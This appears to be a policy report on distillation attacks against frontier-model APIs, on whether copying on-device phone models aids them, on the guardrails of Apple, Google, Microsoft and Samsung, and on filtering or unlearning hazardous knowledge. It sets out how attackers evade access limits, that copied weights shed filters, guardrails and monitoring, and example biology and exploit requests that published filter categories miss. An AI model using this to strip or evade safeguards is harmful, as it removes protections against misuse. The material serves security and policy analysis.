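The second premise depends partly on what the API returns. Commercial APIs return at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens at each position, and usually only for text that the teacher wrote. That rules out both training on full soft labels and on-policy distillation in the form that Tang and Yang tested. If the teacher's developer cooperates, a student that writes a 1,000-token answer gets 1,000 comparisons with the teacher's probabilities, whereas through an API it usually gets none.

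Providers increasingly withhold the teacher's raw reasoning too. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google typically summarises Gemini's reasoning before users see it. Anthropic (2026) says in its September threat report that Claude now summarises its reasoning, partly to make the transcripts less useful for training another model.

A customer can still train on the teacher's written answers. They can also use the teacher's grades of the student's answers as the reward in reinforcement learning, or have the teacher write tasks for the student to practise on. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes all three in real campaigns. DeepSeek, for example, had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria.

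The case for the second premise is clearest when the teacher is a grader. A common way to learn from grades is to have the student answer the same question several times and reinforce the better attempts. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare and the queries are wasted. With success rate p and k independent attempts, the chance of a useful mixture is

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

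With eight attempts per question, a student that succeeds 2% of the time gets a mixture of successes and failures on 15% of questions, while one that succeeds 30% of the time gets a mixture on 94%. The stronger student therefore learns from about six times as many questions for the same number of queries.

A copied student helps less when the attacker trains it on the API's written answers, because one dataset can train any number of students, as DeepSeek's 800,000 samples did. A student that starts out better scores higher after training on the same samples, but it reduces the number of queries only if the attacker stops once it reaches a target score.

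Researchers also disagree about how much of a distilled student's new ability comes from the teacher. Tang and Yang cite studies in which a model that hadn't been through distillation matched or beat the distilled version when both could try each problem many times. This suggests that distillation partly makes existing abilities more reliable. If so, a more capable starting model has more ability for distillation to bring out. They also cite a report on Alibaba's Qwen3 in which distillation raised the success rate even over 64 attempts, which suggests that the student gained new ability. Either way, the quality of the starting model matters, which favours a large free model over a small copied one.

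### From a thousand examples to millions

Distilling reasoning can take little data. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Gemini, which Google's API still returned in full at the time. It solved 50% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, up from 27% before the training. A model trained on all 59,000 questions from which they had chosen the 1,000 solved just one more of the 30 problems. A model trained on a random 1,000 solved only 37%.

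This worked because the Qwen model had already learned a great deal of mathematics. It mainly needed to learn to work through problems at length, which a thousand good examples could teach it. Skills that the starting model lacks, or that cover many kinds of task, take far more examples. OpenThoughts3, a public reasoning dataset also from 2025, has 1.2 million examples in mathematics, programming and science. In 2026, Aneesh and colleagues used 40,000 traces for a single chemistry skill, and most of the campaigns against Claude that Anthropic reported involved millions of exchanges.

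One training example may take many exchanges, because a coding agent may send dozens of requests to finish a single task. At 50 exchanges per task, the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company MiniMax would come to 260,000 tasks, fewer than DeepSeek's 800,000 samples.

At the low end of this range, starting from a copied model can't save many queries, because only a thousand are needed. At the high end it could save more, but the data there teaches long tasks that use tools. Phone-sized models are weakest at these tasks, so a copied one probably wouldn't bring much of the skill.

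### The cost of a million queries

A worked example makes it easier to see when copying would pay. The figures are assumptions chosen for round numbers, not any provider's prices:

- The attacker sends one million queries, each with 1,000 tokens of prompt and 5,000 tokens of answer.
- The API costs $3 per million prompt tokens and $15 per million answer tokens, so a query costs $0.078.
- Copying the phone model and getting it to run in training software takes $20,000 of skilled work.
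- Training makes one pass over the resulting 6 billion tokens, at 6 operations per parameter per token. Rented chips do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for $3 an hour.

| | Open start, 3B | Open start, 31B | Copied start, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | $78,000 | $78,000 | $78,000 |
| Copying the model | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Training | $200 | $2,300 | $200 |
| Total | $78,200 | $80,300 | $98,200 |

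For the same number of queries, starting from the copied student costs $20,000 more than starting from an open model of the same size, and is worth the money only if the resulting model is better. Starting from an open model ten times as large adds only about $2,100. Even with several passes over the data, training would cost much less than the queries, so the attacker has little financial reason to use a small model.

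Now suppose the copy reaches the same level with fewer queries. If X is the cost of copying, N the number of queries the open start needs and c the price of each, the copy pays for itself when it saves a fraction f of the queries such that

f > X / (N × c)

f has to exceed 26% for a campaign of one million queries, but only 2% for one of 13 million, which would cost about $1 million. The cost of copying would not deter a large campaign if the copy had even a slight advantage. However, the saving has to be measured against the best free model the attacker could start from. If a 31B open model learns more from each query than the copied 3B model does, f is negative and the copy never pays for itself, however large the campaign.

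### The campaigns of 2026

Within two weeks of each other in February 2026, three American AI companies described large attempts to distil their models. OpenAI wrote to a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and written code to collect outputs for distillation, according to a Reuters story in The News. Bloomberg, in the Taipei Times (2026), quotes OpenAI accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories.

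Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group inferred from the breadth of the questions that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It didn't name the culprit, but attributed such attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world.

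Anthropic gave the most detail, though all the counts are its own. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it told US senators about a larger campaign by Alibaba (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*), and its September threat report described several more.

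| Accused company | When | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | reported in February | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | reported in February | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | reported in February | over 13 million | coding agents, tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | coding sessions, judging answers |
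| Alibaba | April to June | nearly 29 million | – |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | reasoning traces |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | reasoning traces, cleaning training data |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | reasoning traces |

By September the figure for Alibaba had grown to 151 million training queries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*.

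The accused firms have said little. DeepSeek and its parent company didn't immediately respond to Reuters in February, and Alibaba hadn't responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper published its article on the June accusation. That article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In its September report, Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of training on Claude transcripts it had bought from data vendors.

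The Chinese government answered more fully after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the American accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short time between American and Chinese releases, presumably to suggest that there was no time to copy. That point is weak if Anthropic is right about MiniMax. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

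### How much the distillers gained

The number of exchanges measures how much the firms asked, and only indirectly how much their models improved. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, said that the evidence of distillation was strong but that its importance was unclear from public information. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese companies keep up. Distillation can speed up or replace some phases of training, mostly by supplying data, but firms can't use it to steal a whole model. Toner testified in April, before the largest campaigns came to light.

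The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) reached a much stronger conclusion in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* names six firms and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which shows how much the firms wanted the data but doesn't measure its effect on their models.

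Some details of the advisory are also hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI and Anthropic released those two models in August and September 2025, after that period and long after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later updates. They also list gpt-oss-20b, whose weights are free to download, among the models that Moonshot distilled.

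The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic argues on the same page that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported. According to an AI-generated summary published by Caixin Global (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called distillation an essential technique and asked for narrow legal remedies instead of sweeping restrictions in a July letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. Nvidia sells chips to the companies those restrictions would affect.

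The distillers probably gained something worth a lot of effort, since they kept returning for more. It remains uncertain how much it improved their models.

The first premise is weaker still, though, if the agencies are right about Moonshot. They say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and Moonshot published K3's weights. Anyone who wanted to start from a model partly trained on a frontier model's data could then download K3 for free instead of copying a student from a phone, and K3 is much larger than a phone model.

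### What held the campaigns back

The accused firms all had their own models to start from, including Kimi, Qwen and GLM, some of which are among the best open-weight models in the world. They still sought millions of exchanges with the teacher, which suggests that they lacked its outputs rather than a better model to train on them.

Most of their obstacles concerned access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and the three firms Anthropic named in February needed thousands of accounts to reach it. Anthropic also says that Zhipu first tried to distil the cyber skills of Claude Fable, gave up when Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results, and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Starting from a better student wouldn't have solved that problem.

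Detection hasn't stopped the campaigns. At its July rate of about 860,000 exchanges a day, DeepSeek would have needed about four hours to match the total Anthropic reported in February. The figures may partly reflect better counting, but they show no decline. Some firms, such as SenseTime, also got data without querying the model themselves. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers purchased conversations harder to stop than direct attacks.

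A model that needs fewer queries would, in principle, also attract less attention, which is the best link between the argument's second and third premises. A 20% saving would have cut MiniMax's 13 million exchanges to 10.4 million. The smaller campaign is unlikely to have escaped notice, since Anthropic also detected DeepSeek's 150,000. The saving would matter more for a campaign small enough to hide among ordinary customers, but a campaign of that size would have few queries to save.

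A lack of computing power also limits some attackers. Fine-tuning a phone-sized student takes little of it, as in the earlier example, but reinforcement learning on a model the size of Kimi K3 takes many advanced chips. Anthropic makes this point about distillation at scale. A copied phone model doesn't relieve the shortage unless the attacker is content with a small model.

Governments and providers have since focused on access too. In June the White House told US agencies to work with AI companies against malicious distillation, according to Caixin Global's summary. The September advisory recommends better detection, more information sharing between companies, and subtly altered answers for suspected distillers. Anthropic now checks the identity of some suspicious users and has made Claude's hidden reasoning harder to recover. China has warned of countermeasures if Washington tries to hold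 back China's AI industry. Toner cautions that measures against distillation can also flag legitimate customers and make American products less competitive.

### A phone model that beats every open model of its size

The argument works best for an attacker who needs a small model. Suppose Apple's next 3-billion-parameter model is clearly better than any open model of that size, and a rival phone maker wants a model that fits in the same memory. The rival can't start from a 31B model, so the first premise holds for the models it can use. Its starting model then limits it, and starting from Apple's instead would save queries in proportion to Apple's lead.

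Even in this case, most of the benefit would come from the copy. The rival would already have Apple's model, and further distillation could add only what a model that small can learn. The rival could also avoid the API by distilling from a large open-weight model, which would provide soft labels for free, with no provider monitoring for suspicious customers. If it shipped a model built on Apple's weights, the two models' shared mistakes might reveal the copying. The rival's lead might also not last, since small open models are improving quickly.

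The copy would be more valuable if the student had learned from something the API withholds. Google could have given Apple Gemini's full soft labels or raw reasoning, which ordinary customers can't buy. A thief could then use the copy to generate any amount of similar reasoning without querying Google. That reasoning would still come from a small model, and DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models already produce stronger reasoning for free. The thousand Gemini traces used to train s1 have also been public since 2025. Apple has said only that it used "outputs", so outsiders can't tell whether its models learned from soft labels or raw reasoning.

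Before they ship a phone model, Apple and Google could measure its head start. They could train it and the best open models on the same 10,000 answers from Gemini, then on 20,000 and 40,000, and compare the scores each time. If the phone model reached a given score with half as many answers as any open model needed, f would be 50% and the argument would be worth taking seriously. The test should include open models too large for a phone, because most attackers can use them.

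## How Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung limit their on-device models

A phone's owner normally reaches its model through software that the phone maker or an app developer controls. That software can block a request, pass it to a server or offer only a few tasks, such as summarising a message. Someone who copies the weights and runs them on another computer doesn't have to use that software. How well a limit holds up after copying therefore depends on whether the company put it in the software or in the weights.

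| Where the limit is | Example | After someone copies the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the weights | a fact the model never learned | holds until the thief trains the model on it or supplies it in a prompt |
| Trained into the weights | refusing a harmful request | holds until further training removes it |
| Filters around the model | a second model that blocks harmful prompts | gone |
| Programming interface | apps can ask only for a summary | gone |
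| Contract terms | a ban on certain uses | binds only people who agreed to it |
| Kept on a server | a larger model or a search service | the thief never gets it |

In Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, one of the company's safety engineers compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but harm gets through only where the holes line up. Suppose one filter misses 10% of harmful requests, the model answers 20% of those that reach it, and a second filter misses 10% of the harmful answers. If the three fail independently, the share of harmful requests that succeed is

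0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.2%

A copy without the filters answers 20%, a hundred times as many, and retraining can raise that to nearly 100%. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because a request disguised well enough to get past one filter may also get past the other. The filters then block fewer requests than in this example, so a thief gains less by copying the model without them.

### Apple's advice and guardrails

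Apple (2025) recommended its on-device model for summarising, picking out details from text, short dialogue and creative writing. In the same talk, Apple told developers not to use the model as a calculator or to write code, and not to rely on it for facts unless they had verified its knowledge of the subject. When the speaker asked for ten popular bagel flavours, the model listed them but described a plain bagel as covered in toppings. She suggested that this level of knowledge might suit a bakery game.

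Apple says the model's knowledge is limited because of its size. Apple's advice doesn't stop the model from answering, and a copy of the model would give the same answers as the one on the phone. The knowledge is also limited only in a relative sense, since a Llama model of the same size recalled 95% of the best-known facts in Li's test.

Apple's main safety limits are guardrails that check the on-device model's input and output. They include separate models that Apple trained to intercept harmful prompts. When a guardrail blocks something, the app gets an error instead of an answer. Someone who steals the model has no reason to run the guardrails, except perhaps to practise getting past them on other people's phones.

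Apple uses a "safety taxonomy" to identify sensitive content, but its announcements don't list the categories, so readers can't tell whether a question about growing a virus or exploiting a software flaw would trigger a guardrail. Apple has also changed the guardrails to block fewer harmless requests, in iOS 26.4 and again in iOS 27, according to its *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026). Apple doesn't say whether it did this by making the filter more accurate or by making it more lenient, which would also let more harmful requests through.

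Apple builds some safety into the weights by training its models to respect the taxonomy's boundaries. In 2025 it put further safety data into the adapters for individual features, though a thief could leave those adapters off. Apple also trains the model to follow a developer's instructions over a user's prompt, which helps an app keep its users within bounds. But whoever runs a copy writes both the instructions and the prompts, so this training does not restrain them.

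Developers can also change the model's behaviour without copying it. In 2025 Apple offered them a Python toolkit for training "rank 32" adapters, which teach the model new skills. An adapter changes each weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, one 32 columns wide and the other 32 rows high. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, the adapter needs 2 × 2,048 × 32 = 131,072 numbers, about 3% of the original 4.2 million. Training an adapter normally requires the base model's weights, so a toolkit that runs on a developer's own computer presumably includes them in some form, which would mean some developers already had much of what a thief would have to extract.

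Apple's programming interface does little to restrict what people ask. On a Mac, anyone can chat with the on-device model through the `fm` command or from a Python program. The interface does limit how much text the model can handle at once, to 8,192 tokens according to Apple's 2026 sample code. Apple trained its 2025 model on sequences of up to 65,000 tokens. If the 2026 models were trained similarly, the limit is probably due to the device's memory and speed, and a copy on a workstation could handle much longer documents.

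### What Apple keeps on its servers

According to MacRumors, a program called the System Orchestrator sends each request to an on-device or server model, depending on how complex the request is and what personal context it needs. Answers about current events come from Apple's World Knowledge Service. Subramanya described the quality of Apple's best server model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, as "similar to Gemini frontier models". Apple lists the new Siri among the features that rely on server models.

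App developers can also switch between models. In Apple's demonstration, a craft app identifies an origami project using the on-device model, then switches to the server model to suggest new projects, partly because the server model has "broader world knowledge".

A copied phone model doesn't include the server models or the knowledge service. This is the limit in Apple's design that copying can't remove, but a thief can partly make up for it by giving the copy a search tool or by using a large open-weight model instead. Sending hard requests elsewhere doesn't itself make the phone model less capable, though it could lead to a less capable model, because a company that answers factual questions from a server has less reason to train a small model to recall facts. Apple hasn't said that it left facts out for this reason.

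The public documentation leaves some of the routing unclear. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) audited what companies had published about privacy in four systems: Apple's developer framework, Apple's private cloud, Google's AICore and Microsoft's Recall, which keeps a searchable record of a PC's screen. It rated controls from 0 to 3 and gave no score where the documents didn't settle a point. None of the four systems got a score on one of the five dimensions, which covers notifying users where data goes. Chung and Badhe work for Google, but they treated its system no more generously than the others.

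### Apple's contract terms

A ban carries more legal weight than advice. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), which compares the policies of 30 developers, notes that model cards may list out-of-scope uses but aren't legally binding. Apple has both kinds of limit. Its developer agreement is a contract, but its advice about facts and arithmetic isn't binding.

That agreement allows adapters only for purposes permitted by Apple's separate acceptable-use requirements for the framework, which Apple can update at any time. Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* reproduces a clause in which developers promise to follow the requirements and "maintain reasonable guardrails" in support of them. The wording may have changed since. According to AppleMagazine, Apple updated its terms for the framework in June 2026 and moved its AI terms into their own subsection.

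The clause covers anyone who uses the framework "or the model accessed by" it. A developer who accepted the agreement and then copied the model would arguably still be bound by it, but a stranger who downloaded the copy from a forum would not have accepted the agreement.

Ordinary users accept different terms, which let Apple limit or end their access to Apple Intelligence for abusive, automated, illegal or otherwise unreasonable use. Losing access would have little effect on someone who runs a copy of the model on another computer.

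Even legitimate developers can find Apple's terms unclear. Apple's `fm` command can let other programs on the same Mac use the models, but its legal notice forbids programmatic use "except as expressly permitted". A developer on Apple's forum asks in *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?* whether an app sold to other people may use this feature.

### Google's narrow functions and its open prompt

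Google relies more on the programming interface, since apps reach Gemini Nano through AICore. Google's *Gemini Nano*, a page for Android developers, lists five functions for specific tasks. They summarise articles and conversations, proofread short chat messages, rewrite them in another style, describe images and transcribe speech. An app that uses only the proofreading function cannot directly ask the model about virology.

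Google's diagram of AICore shows model weights with adapters, so the text functions probably share one general model. If they do, a thief who copies that model can give it any prompt.

Google already gives apps much more than those five functions. Its Prompt API lets an app send Gemini Nano any text, with or without an image. For Nano 4, Google promotes the kind of use that Apple advises against. In one example, the model is asked how much to save from each of the year's 26 paychecks to reach $10,000. Google also planned to let developers write standing instructions, connect the model to outside tools and have it reason before it answers.

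AICore checks both the request and the answer against safety filters, but the developer page doesn't list the subjects they cover. In another of Google's examples, the model judges whether a comment contains profanity or hate speech, so the filters can't block every prompt that contains offensive words.

Other restrictions in AICore protect privacy but don't apply to a copy of the model. Most other software on the phone can't connect to AICore, which has no direct internet access. Google can change the list of permitted software only through a full update of the operating system.

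People can avoid AICore's limits on Nano 4 without copying anything from a phone, because its base model, Gemma 4, is free to download. Google suggests that developers whose phones lack AICore try the models in a separate app, AI Edge Gallery. Gemma 4's Apache licence doesn't restrict what people use the model for, so they can remove its refusals without breaking a contract.

### Microsoft's four filter categories

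In its transparency note for Phi Silica, Microsoft lists answering factual questions from the model's training data as an intended use, while Apple warns against this use. Other intended uses include writing help, simplifying text for people who have trouble reading it, and building prototypes. Microsoft also warns developers not to treat the model as the only source of a fact, and not to use it for medical, legal or other high-stakes decisions without human review.

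Phi Silica and Apple's 2025 model both have about 3 billion parameters, so this difference in advice probably doesn't reflect a large difference in knowledge. Apple now has a server model and a knowledge service for factual questions, while Microsoft promotes Phi Silica for offline work. A list of intended uses is therefore poor evidence of what the weights contain.

Of the four companies, only Microsoft names its filter categories in these documents: violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. In a second document, the platform card, Microsoft explains that the filters check both prompts and answers, and that developers can choose how severe content must be before it is blocked. By default the filters block the most severe content, and Microsoft says this protection remains when a developer relaxes the settings. In the transparency note, however, Microsoft only "strongly" recommends content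 moderation and tells developers to enable it for apps with users. That wording suggests an app could run without moderation, which leaves some doubt about how firm the minimum protection is.

Biology and cybersecurity aren't among the four categories. Consider three requests:

- "How do I poison my neighbour?" is plainly about violence, so the filter should catch it.
- "Why are the cells in my virus culture dying too early?" has nothing to do with any of the four categories, whoever is asking.
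- "Find the memory error in this code and write an input that triggers it" doesn't either, and a programmer might ask it for good reasons.

A request that mentions weapons or killing might count as violence, but a careful attacker would leave those words out. Phi Silica may have learned to refuse some such requests. If it hasn't, copying it removes no protection against the second and third requests, because the original phone or PC software had none.

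Microsoft also restricts who can build on Phi Silica, a "Limited Access Feature" that developers can use only with special authorisation or an access token from Microsoft. Developers with access can load their own adapters, but the context window is limited to about 3,500 tokens, too short for most scientific papers. Someone who steals the model needs neither authorisation nor an access token, and may be able to run the copy with a longer window if the model's training allows it.

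Microsoft first offered Phi Silica only on PCs with a dedicated AI chip, but has extended it to others with a suitable graphics card. Both kinds of PC download the same weights, so the wider release gives more people a chance to copy the model but doesn't change what a copy contains. Microsoft acknowledges that the wider release makes misuse more likely. Its two documents cover only Phi Silica, so the newer Aion models may not have the same filters and rules.

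### How little Samsung publishes

Samsung publishes much less about its own models. In a summary of its training data, Samsung (2026) mentions on-device functions for language processing and translation, image editing, and summarising and analysing text. It doesn't name a model or give a size. It reports about 1 trillion "data points" without defining the term, which could mean anything from single tokens to whole images.

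On safety, Samsung mentions "filtering inappropriate content" and "robust safeguards" for its datasets but gives no further detail. The summary excludes other companies' AI, so it doesn't cover the Gemini Nano models on Samsung's phones.

Samsung's *Galaxy AI* product page mostly describes features. Users can choose to process their data on the device or in the cloud, but drafting and editing text with Writing Assist and summarizing recorded speech both require a network connection, according to the footnotes. Samsung doesn't explain how much of these features works on the device alone. Its assistant, Bixby, searches the web to answer general questions, which makes it less necessary to store many facts on the phone.

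Samsung disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of AI answers, may limit the service for minors in some regions, and warns that other companies' features may have different terms. Neither page lists forbidden uses or filter categories, but this doesn't show that Samsung has none. Chung and Badhe record a control as absent only when there is positive evidence of its absence, and otherwise leave the matter undetermined. By the same standard, a bare mention of "robust safeguards" is very weak evidence that controls exist.

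| | Apple | Google | Microsoft | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested uses | summaries, extracting details, dialogue, creative writing | summaries, proofreading, rewriting, images, speech, open prompts | writing help, factual questions, prototypes | translation, image editing, summaries |
| Advice against | relying on facts; arithmetic; code | – | sole source of facts; high-stakes decisions without review | – |
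| Filters | input and output, categories unpublished | input and output, categories unpublished | violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm | no details |
| Access to the model | open prompts, including from a Mac's command line | task functions and open prompts through AICore | open prompts and text functions, with authorisation | Samsung's own features |
| Terms of use | acceptable-use requirements for developers, usage terms for users | no use restrictions on Nano 4's published base | codes of conduct | Samsung's service terms |

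### Which limits are there for safety

Most of the limits that the companies explain have more to do with reliability and efficiency than with misuse. Apple warns developers away from arithmetic because ordinary code is more reliable. It sets the number of active parameters in Core Advanced for each kind of task to save memory and time. Google offers Nano 4 in two sizes because the smaller one is three times as fast, and advertises that Nano 4 uses up to 60% less battery than earlier versions. The guardrails and filters, however, are clearly there for safety.

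Other limits could serve several purposes, and the companies' documents don't settle which. Microsoft might require authorisation to screen out bad actors, or to manage demand for a feature that is still changing. Apple's restriction on programmatic use might protect its servers, since `fm` can also reach a server model, or it might stop rivals from collecting answers for distillation. Apple removes "unsafe material" from its training data, but it mentions this material alongside profanity, so the phrase could refer to offensive text rather than dangerous science.

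The limits that companies accept to save memory and battery life may protect more against a thief than the guardrails they add for safety. A thief who copies a model leaves the guardrails behind. But a copy of AFM 3 Core is as small as the original, which Apple made small so that it would fit on a phone.

This protection is accidental, however, and the companies are working to remove the weakness it depends on. Apple advertises its 2026 on-device model as better at logic and using tools, and Google advertises better reasoning and mathematics in Nano 4. Improvements that make the phone more useful also make a copy of the model more capable, so a company relying on its model's weakness would have to reassess it with every release.

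### Monitoring and updates

On-device models lack the monitoring that protects cloud models, even before anyone copies them. Microsoft receives no prompts or answers from Phi Silica, and Google's AICore keeps no record of a request after processing it. This protects users' privacy, but it also prevents both companies from seeing most misuse.

Microsoft calls abuse monitoring "essential" as Phi Silica reaches more PCs, but leaves it to app developers. It also advises them not to log prompts and answers without the user's informed consent. An attacker who writes their own app would be responsible for monitoring their own use, so copying Phi Silica's weights removes much less monitoring than copying a cloud model's weights would.

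Losing the ability to update a copied model is a bigger loss. Apple promises to keep improving its model and to fix safety problems, and AICore updates Gemini Nano without any work from app developers. Microsoft advises developers to build in a switch that can turn Phi Silica off quickly if someone finds a problem. None of these measures reaches a copy on another computer, so a company that discovers after release that its model has a dangerous capability cannot fix those copies.

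### No hazard results for the shipped models

None of these documents gives results from tests of hazardous biological knowledge or cyber skill in a shipped model. Apple reports that human graders preferred AFM 3 Core's answers to its predecessor's on 45.6% of prompts, and the predecessor's on 23.3%. It also had people try to provoke harmful answers in the supported languages, but doesn't report what they found. Microsoft states that Phi Silica has no public evaluation metrics. The company's safety reviews cover sensitive or harmful themes, but it doesn't say whether these include biology or cybersecurity.

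Google rated hazardous knowledge as "low" in Gemma 3, an open-weight relative of Nano, which is the closest it comes to a test result for Nano itself. Samsung's two pages contain no test results.

Outsiders can fill part of this gap. They can test the published base models of Nano 4 and Phi Silica, though the shipped versions could give different results because of the companies' later training. Apple's on-device models have no published base, but a Mac owner can use the Python tools to put hundreds of questions to the shipped version with its guardrails in place.

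Suppose someone does this with the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio. The model answers 700 correctly, gets 373 wrong, and the guardrails block 200. The unfiltered score must then lie between the one it would get if every blocked answer were wrong and the one it would get if they were all right:

700 / 1,273 = 55% and (700 + 200) / 1,273 = 71%

If the guardrails blocked few questions, the range would be narrow and the test would give a good estimate of how a copied model would score before any retraining. The test would also show whether Apple's guardrails treat biology as a sensitive subject, which Apple hasn't said. It wouldn't show how much an attacker could raise the score by retraining the copy. Apple could measure that itself, because it has the weights and can switch off the guardrails.

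## Leaving hazardous knowledge out of a student before it ships

Someone who copies a model leaves its guardrails behind but still gets the gaps in its knowledge. A developer can create these gaps by choosing what text the student trains on, by training a finished model to remove its knowledge of a subject, or by removing that knowledge from the teacher and distilling a new student. The value of each method depends on how much work a thief would need to do to fill the gaps.

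### Filtering the training text

Data filtering means removing documents on chosen subjects before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to dangerous biology. Their full filter has two stages:

1. A program looks for words from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model had drawn up the list from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. About 91% of the training documents pass at this stage.
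2. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those it judges hazardous.

The classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training the 6.9-billion-parameter model. That compute depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same text the share would be about 1.9% (0.83% × 6.9/3). A stricter version skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist catches, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage.

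The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of other subjects. A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio, the usual multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, by always picking the longest option, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the options. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

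O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by retraining them on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted the attack for all 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour, so computing power is no real obstacle. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even without the most dangerous material.

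Filtering doesn't help when the attacker supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer given the right abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included that abstract. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no defence worked when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for the right text could also read it without a model.

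The blocklist also removes harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that only 44% of the text flagged by the hazardous-biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* is hazardous, so more than half of what it removes is ordinary science. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduce this loss by removing individual tokens. For example, an article about growing vegetables that mentions salmonella loses only a few words.

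Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous skills, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The largest model then scored near chance on two medical exams. Its biology scores fell slightly, and its scores in other subjects stayed about the same. It predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, leaving the model on par with an ordinary one trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

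### Why unlearning wears off

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge. One method raises the model's loss on hazardous text while keeping it low elsewhere. Another, maximum entropy, trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly over all tokens when a hazardous subject comes up. A third, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction. These methods need little labelled text and little compute, but brief further training usually reverses them.

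Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that training a model to behave as if it lacks some knowledge can leave much of what it needs to relearn that knowledge in its weights. They started with a model of 100 million parameters that had learned English and Korean. They trained a second model on English alone, to represent the ideal result of unlearning Korean, then trained the bilingual model to match the second model's probabilities until the two behaved almost identically. When they retrained both on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

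They also trained a model with random initial weights to match the English-only one, and it learned Korean about as slowly. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's answers whether it lacks knowledge of a subject or just doesn't show it, and has to train the model on that subject to see how quickly it learns.

### Distilling an unlearned teacher

Lee and colleagues turned this result into a method with three steps:

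1. **Unlearn.** Apply an ordinary unlearning method to a trained model, which becomes the teacher.
2. **Add noise.** Make a copy of the teacher and damage its weights.
3. **Distil.** Train the damaged copy on the teacher's soft labels until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skills, or until it has gone through the training data once.

The second step computes the student's starting weights as

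θ(student) = (1 − α) θ(teacher) + α β N

where N is a set of random weights, β scales them and α sets the amount of damage, from 0 to 1. With α and β both at 1, the student starts from scratch.

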